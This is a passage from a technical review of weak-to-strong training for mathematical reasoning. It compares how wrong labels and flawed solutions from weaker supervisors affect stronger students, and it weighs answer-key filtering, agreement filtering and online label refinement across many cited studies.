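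The contrast was similar when GPT-4's prompt contained six noisy calculations and the model received no training. Changing digits reduced its accuracy at addition in proportion to the share of corrupted examples, while dynamic noise destroyed that accuracy even when few examples were corrupted. The prompts described an unusual procedure that GPT-4 had to infer from the examples. Havrilla and Iyer note that other researchers found wrong examples in ordinary language much less harmful.

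### Which kind of slip a weak supervisor makes

Most wrong solutions from a weak supervisor probably resemble dynamic noise. A language model reads its earlier steps as it writes, so it tends to build on its own mistakes, as the supervisor did when it answered 15 in the roommates problem. A wrong final answer is also a sign that an error spread, unless the first mistake was in the last line.

Havrilla and Iyer guess that model-written solutions contain mostly static noise, because models tend to understand the general approach and get details wrong. But they were discussing data that larger models generate for smaller ones. A weak supervisor is less capable than its student and is more likely to get the approach wrong.

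Solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step are closer to static noise than to dynamic noise. GPT-4o's grading of weak models' GSM8K solutions suggested that such solutions are fairly common.

The comparison is also imperfect because Havrilla and Iyer's dynamic errors were random. Randomly corrupted calculations contradict each other, so they mostly prevent the model from learning a method. A supervisor's systematic errors are consistent enough for a student to learn them while its arithmetic stays intact. A real supervisor may therefore do less damage overall than dynamic noise, but more on particular types of question. In addition, a strong student can already add, whereas Pythia-410m had to learn the procedure from corrupted examples.

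Researchers disagree about whether wrong steps in training data do harm when the final answer is correct. *EntroCoT* (2026) reports that they impair fine-tuning. But in *Beyond Semantics* (2025), models trained from scratch on steps unrelated to the problem did about as well as models trained on correct steps. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) describes fine-tuning two small pretrained models for question answering on wrong steps followed by correct answers. According to *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), those models outperformed models trained on correct steps.

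Studies that corrupt the steps of a solution but leave the answer alone are weak evidence about a weak supervisor's wrong solutions, in which the answer is usually wrong as well. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) shows how much the answer line can matter when a model reads a solution. A model with eight billion parameters answered correctly 99% of the time when given corrupted steps and a correct answer line, 35% when given correct steps and a wrong answer line, and 5% when both were wrong. The experiment involved no training, so students may not learn from solutions in the same way, but it is a reason to be careful with studies that corrupt only the steps.

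*Shape of Thought* (2025) trained students on model-written solutions with wrong final answers, and these students sometimes did better than students trained on correct solutions written by people. The proposed reasons are that model-written text is closer to what the student would write itself and that many of the steps are sound. But the solutions came from models at least as capable as the student. A weak supervisor's solutions may also be close to the student's own style, but they probably contain fewer sound steps.

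### Wrong labels in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning on answers spares the student from imitating the supervisor's steps, but a wrong label can still teach it to produce wrong steps of its own. The formula that GRPO uses to score each attempt shows how:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the student attempts the roommates problem eight times and the supervisor's label is 15. Six attempts end in 25 and get a reward of 0, while two ignore "twice", end in 15 and get a reward of 1. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each wrong attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each correct one has an advantage of −0.58. Training therefore makes the student more likely to ignore "twice", although it has never seen the supervisor's solution. If no attempt ends in 15, all the rewards are 0 and the question has no effect on training.

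In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call a wrong label active if the student sometimes produces that answer and inactive if it never does. The student learns errors from active labels, while inactive ones only waste training.

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) measured the damage from wrong labels that were likely to be active. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems, using the model's own wrong answers as the incorrect labels. They varied the share of wrong labels from 10% to 100% and tested on MATH-500 and problems from the AIME and AMC competitions. Compared with training on correct labels, the average score was 1.5 points lower at 10% noise and fell steadily as noise increased, to 9.8 points lower at 100%. The largest loss was 11.4 points,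 on AIME at 100% noise.

Some of what a model learns from reinforcement learning is unrelated to mathematics, such as putting its final answer in a box where the checking program can find it. Zhu and Kang therefore trained another copy with a format-only reward, which it earned for any boxed answer, right or wrong. The model trained entirely on wrong labels did no better than this copy and scored up to 5.6 points lower on some tests, so it had learned nothing useful from its labels beyond the format.

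The training records suggest that the model became more confident in mistakes it already made. Its average reward was 149% higher than in the run with correct labels, because it already tended to give the wrong answers used as labels. Its outputs also lost variety faster, and its solutions to AIME problems averaged 932 tokens, compared with 1,343 after training on correct labels. When allowed several attempts per problem, it scored up to 6.1 points lower than before training.

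Purely random labels did even more harm. With a random whole number from 1 to 1,000 as the label for each problem, the model finished 6.7 to 27.8 points below its untrained score. Random errors were mild in Burns and colleagues' experiment because their random flips left most of the labels correct. These purely random labels gave the student no correct signal to recover, and the occasional reward probably went to a lucky guess.

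Zhu and Kang also tried five modified versions of GRPO on data with 50% wrong labels. None improved on ordinary GRPO by more than 2 points on every benchmark, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO trained on correct labels. One was designed to correct for noise and was given the true error rate, but its correction assumes random errors, and a model's own mistakes are not random.

Reinforcement learning therefore does not prevent copying, although these experiments may exaggerate the problem for weak-to-strong training. The wrong labels were the student's own mistakes, so it could easily produce them. A weak supervisor will also make mistakes that a stronger student never makes, and those labels would be inactive, so the damage depends on how much the two models' mistakes overlap.

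### Why other studies found little damage

Earlier experiments had made reinforcement learning look robust to wrong labels. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on incorrect labels raised its MATH-500 score by 24.1 points. Even random rewards raised it by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct labels, according to the paper's later published version.

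Zhu and Kang started from the same set of supposedly incorrect labels and found that many were correct, including eight in a sample of 20. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the answer key, and some labels gave the correct value in a different form. They used GPT-5 Pro to list the valid answers to each problem and GPT-5 to compare them with the labels, then removed the 16.4% of the data whose labels matched. A manual check of 100 remaining labels found no correct ones.

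The two studies' results are closer than their headline claims. Shao and colleagues emphasise the gain over the untrained model, while Zhu and Kang emphasise the loss relative to correct labels. That loss was 5 points on MATH-500 in the earlier study and 9 in the later one. The hidden correct labels may explain some of this difference, but probably not all. Zhu and Kang used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, ten times the rate that *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) gives for Shao and colleagues.

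Gains on MATH-500 are also weak evidence that a model learned to ignore wrong labels. Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that the gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, and that Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. The cause of the gains is still unresolved. One explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could complete the text of 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model of similar size. Shao and colleagues instead point to clipping, the part of GRPO that limits how far a single update can change a probability. They argue that clipping favours habits the model already has, even when the rewards carry no information.

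Studies that flip rewards at random are easier to reconcile with Zhu and Kang. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses this kind of noise with a single quantity:

J = 1 − (share of wrong solutions rewarded) − (share of right solutions not rewarded)

If 40% of rewards are flipped, a right solution earns the reward 60% of the time and a wrong one 40% of the time, so J is 0.2. On average, training still favours right solutions, but more slowly. At 50%, J is zero and the rewards carry no information. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that fits this pattern, in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. But a Llama model collapsed at 30%, when J was still 0.4, so J alone does not predict whether training will work.

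Gupta and Joshi conclude that the type of error matters more than its frequency. Errors are most dangerous when the student can find a reliable way to earn undeserved rewards. In one arithmetic experiment, a checker that wrongly accepted solutions containing the word "python" left the student with 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. They consider wrong answer labels milder, because a student usually can't exploit them with a single trick that works everywhere. A supervisor that always ignores "twice" may fall somewhere in between, since the student can earn rewards on questions containing that word by ignoring it too. Most of this evidence comes from a single family of models, since 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model used Qwen.

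### Correcting labels during training

Yang, Zhu and colleagues propose a way to replace wrong labels without an answer key. They noticed that early in training, the student's most common answer became more accurate at a similar rate on correctly and incorrectly labelled questions. They attribute this to the student applying what it learns from correctly labelled questions to the others. Later, progress on the incorrectly labelled questions fell behind.

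Their method, online label refinement (OLR), uses the early period. On each pass through the data, it records the student's most common answer to each question and the share of attempts that gave it. After several passes, it replaces a question's label with that answer if the share has been rising and the answer was the most common one on more earlier passes than any other. The label can change again as training continues.

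They tested OLR by training Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 problems. For inactive noise, they replaced labels with text that the model was very unlikely to produce. For active noise, they used wrong answers that the model itself produced during training. The table gives the average score on six mathematics benchmarks. The model's average before this training was 24.8.

| Wrong labels | Active, GRPO alone | Active, with OLR | Inactive, GRPO alone | Inactive, with OLR |
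|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38.2 | 44.0 | 44.5 | 44.9 |
| 30% | 37.0 | 38.7 | 38.7 | 44.4 |
| 50% | 35.5 | 41.9 | 36.1 | 44.9 |
| 70% | 35.0 | 37.2 | 36.8 | 38.9 |
| 90% | 21.7 | 25.1 | 36.2 | 37.4 |

Active noise did more harm than inactive noise at every level, and at 90% it left the student worse than before training. OLR improved every score, by an average of 3.9 points with active noise and 3.6 with inactive noise. The gains varied irregularly, for instance from 1.7 points at 30% active noise to 6.4 at 50%, so small differences between settings probably mean little. With 4,000 problems and 50% active noise, OLR still added 3.6 points.

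At 50% active noise, more than 90% of the answers OLR chose as labels were correct. Dropping either condition lowered that accuracy by about 20 percentage points. A method that trained on the student's most common answers instead of the labels scored 36.9, slightly better than GRPO with half of its labels wrong. The labels were therefore useful only with some way of correcting them.

In the same test, a standard filter from classification scored 18.1, below the untrained model. The filter keeps the examples with the lowest loss, on the assumption that wrong labels are harder to fit. In reinforcement learning, however, a low loss often means only that all attempts at a question earned the same reward, so the filter kept the questions the student could learn least from.

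OLR may work less well with a real weak supervisor. The proof behind it assumes the student initially gives the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong label. If the student also tends to overlook "twice", 15 could become its most common answer, grow more common with training and meet both conditions. The carry-over between questions also requires correct labels on similar questions, which a supervisor with a systematic error may not provide.

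### How artificial errors differ from a supervisor's

Artificial errors help establish causes because, when two sets of labels are equally accurate but the students trained on them differ, the arrangement of the errors must be responsible. The experiments also help filter designers decide which errors to target, since removing a few active or spreading errors may help more than removing many harmless ones. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) tested this idea for reinforcement learning on a model's guesses at the answers. When only a limited number of wrong labels could be corrected, training still collapsed under most ways of choosing them. It did not collapse when the researchers chose the labels whose correction would change the advantages most, though computing that exactly requires the true answers.

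The experiments cannot show how often a given supervisor makes each kind of error. Researchers usually add artificial errors to questions regardless of difficulty, whereas a weak model fails mostly on hard questions. Its errors may therefore leave entire topics without a correct example. The weak and strong models may also share misconceptions because they learned from similar text, and random errors do not reproduce these. A noise level that was safe in an experiment may thus be unsafe with a real supervisor that has the same error rate.

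Zhu and Kang studied naturally occurring errors in BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with human-written database queries meant to answer them. They sampled 600 training examples, corrected the 372 that were wrong, and trained five models of 32 to 685 billion parameters on each version. On a corrected test, models trained on the original data scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than those trained on the corrected data. This suggests that natural errors can be about as harmful as the artificial ones in mathematics, although the error rate was high and the mistakes were made by people, not a weaker model.

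Burns and colleagues compared a weak model's real errors with artificial ones at equal accuracy for single labels. The reasoning studies include no such comparison. Making one would require replacing a weak supervisor's wrong solutions with unrelated wrong solutions to the same questions, then training a second student on the altered set. The difference in performance between the two students would show how much of the harm comes from the pattern in the supervisor's mistakes.

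## Experiments that sort weak solutions by an answer key

An answer-key filter keeps a weak solution only if its final answer is correct. Researchers couldn't use it in a real weak-to-strong setting, where nobody would have the true answers, but in an experiment they can use it to measure how much a student would gain if a filter removed every wrong final answer. They can also reverse the filter and train a student only on solutions with wrong final answers, to find out how much it can still learn from them.

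### Solutions from smaller supervisors

Yuan and colleagues ran the experiment closest to a real weak-to-strong setting, published in March 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference. Their supervisors were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems step by step. Each supervisor wrote one solution to each of a set of harder MATH training problems (levels 3 to 5). Larger Qwen2.5 models, with 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters, then trained on all of a supervisor's solutions, only those with correct final answers, or only those with incorrect ones.

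The table gives each student's average score on five tests: MATH-500, Minerva (undergraduate science and mathematics questions), GPQA (multiple-choice science questions), 40 problems from the AMC competition, and a set of olympiad problems.

| Supervisor | Student | Untrained | All solutions | Correct only | Incorrect only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 7B | 30.71 | 45.57 | 50.76 | 43.77 |
| 7B | 14B | 35.91 | 50.02 | 53.18 | 50.28 |
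| 14B | 32B | 38.92 | 58.73 | 59.83 | 55.94 |

Correct solutions produced the best student in every row, but students trained only on incorrect ones still finished 13 to 17 points above their untrained scores. The paper says that the 7B student learned more from incorrect solutions than from the full set, but in its results that student averaged 43.77 after training on incorrect solutions and 45.57 after training on the full set. Only the 14B student did better when trained on incorrect solutions than on the full set. The difference of 0.26 points means little, since each student answered each test question once and a single AMC problem moves the average by half a point.

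The gain from filtering depends heavily on the supervisor's accuracy. The next table shows this for MATH-500, with the untrained scores of the supervisor and student in brackets.

| Supervisor (own score) | Student (untrained score) | All solutions | Correct only | Gain from filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B (32.2) | 7B (60.2) | 52.0 | 69.2 | 17.2 |
| 1.5B (59.0) | 7B (60.2) | 71.2 | 79.0 | 7.8 |
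| 1.5B (59.0) | 14B (62.2) | 70.2 | 76.0 | 5.8 |
| 7B (77.8) | 14B (62.2) | 80.0 | 80.8 | 0.8 |
| 14B (80.6) | 32B (60.4) | 83.6 | 83.8 | 0.2 |

With the 0.5B supervisor, unfiltered training lowered the student's score by 8 points, while filtered training raised it by 9. Unfiltered training on MATH also failed for Yang and colleagues, whose supervisor was even less accurate. The 14B supervisor made few errors, and filtering them out added almost nothing. The fourth row is less certain because the paper gives the unfiltered score as 80.0 in one place and 78.8 in another.

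The paper's headline figure depends on the filter. Its abstract reports that weak supervision recovers close to 94% of the gains from reinforcement learning. This matches the result for the 7B student and 1.5B supervisor on MATH-500, where the same student trained by reinforcement learning scored 80.2:

(79.0 − 59.0) / (80.2 − 59.0) = 94%

The 79.0 comes from training on correct solutions only. Without the answer key, the student scored 71.2 and the ratio is 58%.

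The ratio can also make a bad result look good. On AMC, the 7B supervisor scored 65.0, the 14B student trained by reinforcement learning scored 60.0, and the 14B student trained on all of the supervisor's solutions scored 57.5. The last score is the lowest, but the ratio is 150% because the formula divides one student's shortfall from the supervisor (−7.5) by the other's (−5).

### How much of the gain is a matter of form

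These students probably learned, in part, just how to write out an answer. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 14% on GPQA, below the 25% or so expected from guessing among four options, probably because it often failed to give an answer the checking program could read. After training only on incorrect mathematics solutions, it scored 36%. GPQA and Minerva, its two worst tests before training, account for about 70% of its total improvement across the five tests. On AMC, it solved only one more problem than before.

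The students' solutions also got longer. On AMC, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average response grew from 883 to 1,546 tokens after training on all of the 1.5B supervisor's solutions. Reinforcement learning lengthened it only to 1,122.

An example from Yuan and colleagues shows how a wrong solution can contain a useful method. The problem asks for the last digit of the number of sequences of up to ten sets, where each set contains only numbers from 1 to 10 and includes everything in the set before it. In a sequence of n sets, each number can first appear in any of the n sets or not appear at all, which makes n + 1 choices. The total is therefore 2¹⁰ + 3¹⁰ + … + 11¹⁰. The supervisor found this sum but wrote that 5¹⁰ ends in 0 rather than 5, so it answered 0 when the correct answer is 5. Before training, the student assumed three choices per number regardless of n and answered 9. After training on the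 supervisor's solutions, it used the right method and answered correctly. An answer-key filter would discard a solution like the supervisor's.

### Why a small supervisor did better than a large one

Yuan and colleagues argue that a supervisor's ability to reason step by step matters more than its size or accuracy. They compared the 1.5B supervisor with Qwen2.5-32B, which is 21 times larger but had not gone through the same reinforcement learning. The two were about equally accurate on MATH-500, at 59.0% and 60.4%, but the 7B student reached 71.2% with the small supervisor and 67.2% with the large one. On AMC, the small supervisor scored 27.5% and the large one 42.5%, but the student scored 52.5% with the small supervisor and 40.0% with the large one. Among supervisors without the reinforcement learning, increasing the size from 1.5B to 32B made no meaningful difference to the student.

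This comparison doesn't isolate reasoning ability. The reinforcement learning had rewarded the 1.5B supervisor for correct answers to MATH training problems, and the students' questions came from the same source, so the supervisor had probably practised on many of the questions it later answered for the students. In the standard weak-to-strong experiment, the supervisor labels only questions that are new to it. Here, it may have been more accurate on the students' questions than on the test, which could explain part of its advantage.

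The sorted sets also differ in size and difficulty. If the supervisors were right about as often on the training questions as on MATH-500, the 1.5B supervisor's correct set was about 1.4 times as large as its incorrect set, and the 14B supervisor's was about four times as large. The incorrect sets also contain more of the hard questions, because supervisors tend to get those wrong. Both differences make it difficult to compare correct solutions with incorrect ones. They matter less when comparing correct solutions with the full set, because the student trained on correct solutions did better with less data.

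### Wrong solutions from a stronger model

Other studies have compared correct and incorrect solutions more carefully, but with solutions from models that were not weaker than the student. *Shape of Thought* had Gemma-2-27B-IT write 64 solutions to each question, then picked one correct and one incorrect solution for each question that had both, and kept the two sets the same size. The students had between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters. The table shows the best score that the smallest Gemma student, Gemma-2-2B, reached during training. Countdown asks for a way to combine given numbers to reach a target, and has no human-written solutions.

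| Test | Human-written solutions | Incorrect solutions | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| GSM8K | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 22% | 26% | 29% |
| Countdown | – | 16% | 36% |

Correct solutions did better on every test except GSM8K, where the difference was 2 points and each training set had only 594 solutions. On MATH, the human-written solutions were a weak baseline, because training on them did not raise Gemma-2-2B's MATH-500 score above the 17% it reached without training when its prompt contained four examples. Training on incorrect solutions raised that score by 2 points.

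The same paper also tested solutions that were wrong throughout. The researchers had Gemma-2-27B-IT write these for MATH problems, using invented formulas and false lemmas. They then mixed them with correct solutions in different proportions and trained Gemma-2-2B on each mixture. Its score on MATH-500 was 23% with no flawed solutions, 18% when a quarter were flawed, 14% at half, 12% at three quarters and 8% when all were flawed. The last score is below the 12% the model scored before training, with no examples in its prompt.

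This result limits how much a familiar style can explain. At the start of training, the student's loss was 0.59 on the fully flawed solutions, 0.58 on the ordinary incorrect ones and 0.57 on the correct ones, compared with 0.86 on human-written ones. The student predicted all three kinds of model-written solution about equally well, but its final scores were 8%, 19% and 23% respectively, so the content of the steps must have made the difference.

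### Almost no difference between right and wrong

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, found that incorrect solutions were nearly as useful for training as correct ones. They had Qwen3-4B answer 3,000 mathematics questions 16 times each, which produced 22,222 correct solutions and 25,778 incorrect ones. They then trained four students of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on each set. The average score across the students and five mathematics benchmarks rose from 15.9% before training to 34.4% with correct solutions and 33.5% with incorrect ones. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had the largest gap between the two, at 2.5 points.

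This was not weak-to-strong training, even though two of the students were larger than Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-4B had already learned to reason at length, and 46% of its attempts at the 3,000 questions were correct. Qwen3-4B-Base, a student of the same size that had only been pretrained, solved 13% of the questions before its training in the experiment.

That student then improved on the same questions after seeing only wrong answers to them. It reached 35%, compared with 36% after training on correct solutions. If it had simply memorised the wrong answers, its score should have fallen. One possible reason it did not is that the student saw up to 16 wrong solutions per question, whose scattered errors could cancel out, unlike a weak supervisor's systematic errors.

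Yu and colleagues acknowledge that many of the incorrect solutions were also nearly correct. In one example, the task is to multiply 8/4 × 12/8 × 16/12 and so on up to 2008/2004. Almost everything cancels, which leaves 2008/4 = 502. The incorrect solution cancelled the terms properly but started and ended one term too late, which gave 503/2. Yu and colleagues therefore apply their conclusion mainly to local mistakes and not to solutions whose reasoning breaks down.

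Their best evidence that students learn the form of reasoning comes from problems the students could already solve. Qwen3-8B-Base trained on solutions to 444 problems that it had answered correctly in at least seven of eight attempts, and Qwen3-14B-Base trained on solutions to 643 problems chosen the same way. Both improved about as much on other tests as they did after training on 3,000 randomly chosen problems. The training solutions were correct and came from Qwen3-4B, a smaller model than either student. The students had little to learn about problems they could already solve, so most of the benefit probably came from learning to write longer and more organised solutions.

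If so, a filter can discard many questions without doing much harm, provided that enough solutions remain. In another test by Yu and colleagues, students did about equally well with solutions to 500 problems as with solutions to 16,000, when the total number of sampled solutions was the same. But students did worse when they had very few correct solutions. Qwen3-1.7B-Base scored 20.4% after training on 512 correct solutions, and 26.4% when the researchers added five times as many incorrect ones. The benefit of adding incorrect solutions shrank as the number of correct ones grew, and part of it may come from the extra training updates that a larger set involves.

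The choice of loss made little difference to the comparison. Yu and colleagues also trained students with a loss of −p, which lacks the extra weight that the usual loss puts on tokens the student finds unlikely. If that weight caused much of the copying, incorrect solutions should have done less harm under −p, but the average gap between correct and incorrect solutions only narrowed from 1.0 to 0.8 points. On solutions averaging about 9,000 tokens, Qwen3-4B-Base did worse with −p than with the usual loss (40.5% against 45.6%), even though the solutions were a mix of long attempts with many changes of direction.

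### An experiment in which filtering seemed to hurt

In *Hint Tuning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) report a case in which removing incorrect solutions lowered the student's score. They were training models that already reason at length to write shorter solutions. The student wrote its own training solutions, so there was no weaker supervisor. After training on all 1,000 solutions, it scored 50.0% on AIME 2025 and 53.3% on HMMT 2025, another mathematics competition. After training on only the 421 correct ones, it scored 43.3% and 33.3%.

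This is weak evidence against filtering. Each competition has 30 problems, and the scores seem to come from single attempts, so the differences would be only two and six problems. In the paper's main results, which average 16 attempts per problem, what appears to be the same model trained on all 1,000 solutions scored only 32.7% on HMMT, about the same as the filtered model's 33.3%. The 20-point loss may therefore be mostly chance.

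The filter also removed more than half of the data, especially the long solutions to hard problems. The standard deviation of solution length fell from about 36,300 tokens to 8,300. A fairer test would have compared the 421 correct solutions with 421 others of similar length. The student scored 73.3% on AIME 2025 before training, so both versions of the training lowered its score on that test. The results from Fan and colleagues may reflect the harm of shortening a capable model's reasoning more than the value of wrong answers.

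### Right answers with wrong steps

An answer-key filter also has the weakness of keeping any solution with a correct last line. *Shape of Thought* gives the example of a problem about counting the ways to choose four courses from six, including English and at least one of algebra and geometry. Gemma-2-27B-IT counted the programmes with both mathematics courses three times and never counted those with only one. Its total, 3 + 3 + 3 = 9, happens to be right. The researchers manually checked ten of the model's solutions with correct answers and judged four to be fundamentally flawed. Of ten solutions with incorrect answers, six had only minor problems. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that the final answer is only a rough guide to a solution's quality.

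Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, measured the problem with a program that checks every step. They used iGSM, a collection of computer-generated word problems for which the quantities each step should use are known. They trained small models (124 million parameters) from scratch on valid solutions to problems of up to 15 operations. At 15 operations, only 0.5% of the models' correct answers had invalid steps. The share rose to 7.5% at 20 operations and 31.6% at 23, both beyond the range of the training problems.

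Many of these faults would be hard to notice. At 23 operations, about half of the invalid solutions with correct answers had no arithmetic errors or internal contradictions. Almost all of these used the wrong quantity in some step, which a reader could find only by checking the solution against the question. Leaving out "twice" in the roommates problem is a similar fault, since 10 + 5 = 15 is correct arithmetic.

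The 31.6% figure is probably too high for ordinary mathematics. iGSM uses arithmetic modulo 23, so two different quantities often have the same value, and a multiplication by zero can erase an earlier mistake. At 23 operations, these two coincidences explain the correct final answer in more than 90% of the solutions whose only fault was a wrong quantity. Both are less common in GSM8K or MATH. The increase with difficulty is more likely to carry over. If it does, an answer-key filter would let through more faulty reasoning on hard questions than on easy ones.

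### Whether the faulty steps matter

Two experiments had opposite results on whether training on solutions with correct answers but faulty steps harms a student. In both, researchers swapped the written steps between problems, so that each question came with its own correct answer but with steps from a different problem. An answer-key filter would keep these solutions because their answers are correct, so the experiments provide little evidence about the faulty solutions it removes.

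In *Beyond Semantics*, the task was to find a path through a maze, and the steps were the record of a search algorithm. On one type of maze, a model trained on answers alone solved 10.0% of the problems, compared with 79.9% for a model trained with the correct records and 83.3% for one trained with swapped records. On another type, the model trained with swapped records solved 89.1%, compared with 56.2% for the one trained with correct records.

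Puduppully and colleagues tried the same with iGSM and found that swapped steps were worse than no steps. Within the training range, the model trained on valid steps solved almost every problem, the one trained on answers alone solved 87.6%, and the one trained on swapped steps solved 81.7%. Many of these problems were short, which raised the averages. On the hardest, with 15 operations, the scores were 98.8% with valid steps, 24.7% with answers alone and 19.9% with swapped steps. On even longer problems, the model trained on swapped steps did little better than one that always answers 0, which would be right about 15% of the time.

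They suggest that the difference comes from the tasks. Longer iGSM problems need more calculations in sequence, which a model may not be able to do without writing them down. The unfamiliar mazes have new layouts but the same grid size. If this is right, the iGSM result is the better guide to school mathematics, where later steps also depend on earlier results.

Invalid steps can still be useful in arithmetic. When Puduppully and colleagues scrambled the tokens in the first 10% of each solution's sentences, the model trained on them did as well as one trained on clean solutions. With 30% of the sentences scrambled, it solved 75% of the 15-operation problems, three times as many as the model trained on answers alone. The scrambled text still contained the names and numbers from the right problem, and the remaining sentences were intact. This agrees with the finding from deliberately corrupted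 data that students tolerate local damage when the surrounding steps are sound.

When the maze experiments mixed right and swapped records, accuracy fell as the share of swapped records grew, then recovered as they came to dominate. The researchers conclude that consistency matters more than meaning in their task. An imperfect filter also leaves a mixture, so removing only some of the faulty solutions might not always help. But this pattern comes from small models trained from scratch on mazes, and the fully flawed MATH solutions showed no such recovery.

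### When wrong solutions are worth keeping

Claims that wrong solutions are useful mostly rest on comparisons with no training or with human-written solutions. The case for filtering rests on comparing training on all the weak solutions with training on only the correct ones. Yuan and colleagues made that comparison with smaller supervisors, and training on only the correct solutions gave better results on average for all three students. The two claims are compatible because a wrong solution can be better than nothing and still be worse than a correct one.

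How much a student benefits probably depends largely on how it answers before training. A model that answers too briefly or in the wrong format can learn to answer better from almost any organised solution, while one that already reasons at length has less to learn from the form and can still copy the errors. The benefits seen with older pretrained models may therefore be smaller for current ones. In *Shape of Thought*, Qwen2.5-1.5B already solved 53% of MATH-500 before training and gained little on mathematics from any of the solutions.

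The kind of mistake also matters, because a student can still learn a sound method from a solution with one mistake near the end, but not from one built on an invented formula. Weak supervisors probably invent formulas more often on questions far beyond their ability, which would help explain why the 0.5B supervisor's unfiltered solutions lowered its student's score. A supervisor that gets most questions right produces fewer wrong solutions to filter out, and its remaining errors are more likely to be small.

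A filter that judges the steps of a solution might do better than an answer key, which discards sound methods that end in a small mistake and keeps lucky guesses. Filtering by answer key also changes the mix of questions, so some of the gain may come from that change rather than from removing errors. To separate the two effects, researchers could have a weak supervisor answer each question many times, then train one copy of the student on a correct solution to each question and another on an incorrect solution to the same question. If the student already reasoned at length before training, the difference between the two copies would mostly reflect the errors rather than the form of the solutions.

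## Keeping solutions on which the weak and strong models agree

Agreement between the weak supervisor and the strong student can partly replace an answer key. If the two models solve a problem separately and reach the same final answer, that answer is more likely to be right than one the supervisor reached alone. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (Yang et al., 2024), which posed the problem of copied errors for worked solutions, builds a two-stage method on this idea. Stage I uses an agreement filter to pick out solutions that are probably right, and trains the student on them. Stage II trains the student to avoid solutions that are probably wrong.

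The models are now old. The student was Llama2-70b, released in 2023, and the supervisors were Llama2-7b, Gemma-2b and Mistral-7b, released in 2023 or early 2024.

### How the filter works

For each training question, the supervisor writes one solution and the student writes another. The student has not yet been trained on the task, so its prompt includes four of the supervisor's solutions, chosen at random, as examples. The question stays in the training set only if the two final answers match. For example, the roommates problem would be dropped if the supervisor answered 15 and the student answered 25.

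Every remaining question has two solutions with the same final answer. Yang and colleagues could therefore train one version of the student on the supervisor's solutions, one on the student's own and one on both.

The GSM8K experiment included a second round. The version trained on weak solutions and the version trained on its own solutions answered all the questions again, and the questions on which they agreed became the new training set. This check is less independent than the first round's because both versions started from the same model and had just learned the same final answers. A wrong answer that passed the first check is therefore likely to pass the second.

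### Why agreement raises purity

Suppose the supervisor is right with probability p and the student with probability q, independently of each other. When both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer with probability c. The filter then keeps a correct answer with probability pq and a wrong one with probability (1 − p)(1 − q)c, so the share of kept answers that are correct is

purity = pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)c)

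The table gives two worked examples, each with 1,000 questions. The accuracies are close to those of Gemma-2b and the prompted Llama2-70b on GSM8K and MATH, but the 6% value for c is a guess.

| | Grade-school problems | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's accuracy (p) | 25% | 12% |
| Student's accuracy (q) | 56% | 12% |
| Both right | 140 | 14 |
| Both wrong | 330 | 774 |
| Both wrong with the same answer | 20 | 46 |
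| Purity of the kept set | 88% | 24% |

The same filter with the same c gives a clean training set in one case and a mostly wrong one in the other. When both models are usually wrong, matching wrong answers outnumber the questions that both get right, even if wrong answers rarely match.

The answers on which the two models agree are more accurate than the supervisor's answers overall only if q / (1 − q) is greater than c. Here q is the student's accuracy, and c is the chance that the models' answers match when both are wrong. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers always match, so c is 1 and the student has to be right more than half the time. If c is 6%, a student that is right on 6% of questions helps a little.

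Systematic errors shared by both models raise c. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models were both wrong on one set of multiple-choice questions, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time. At that rate, the purity in the grade-school illustration would be only 50%. On open questions, c should usually be lower.

Matching final answers is also a crude measure, since it ignores how strongly the models disagree. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) describes a graded alternative. A second model reads the first model's answer and assigns a probability to each token, and the score is

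exp(− average log probability per token)

If the second model gives every token a probability of 0.5, the score is 2, and if it gives every token 0.1, the score is 10. A high score suggests a wrong answer. This saves computation because the second model doesn't have to write its own solution. On a long solution, however, unfamiliar wording would also raise the score.

### The purity that the filter achieved

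On GSM8K, the kept answers were 88.0% correct with Gemma-2b as supervisor, 89.8% with Llama2-7b and 92.4% with Mistral-7b. Gemma-2b solved only 25.2% of the test questions, so the agreement filter removed most of its wrong answers.

The published purities for MATH are much lower: 46.1% with Llama2-7b as supervisor, about 30% with Gemma-2b and about 25% with Mistral-7b. Only the Llama2-7b figure is for the filter alone. Yang and colleagues thought the sets kept with the other two supervisors were too small to train on, so they added randomly chosen questions on which the models had disagreed, and the published figures are for the combined sets.

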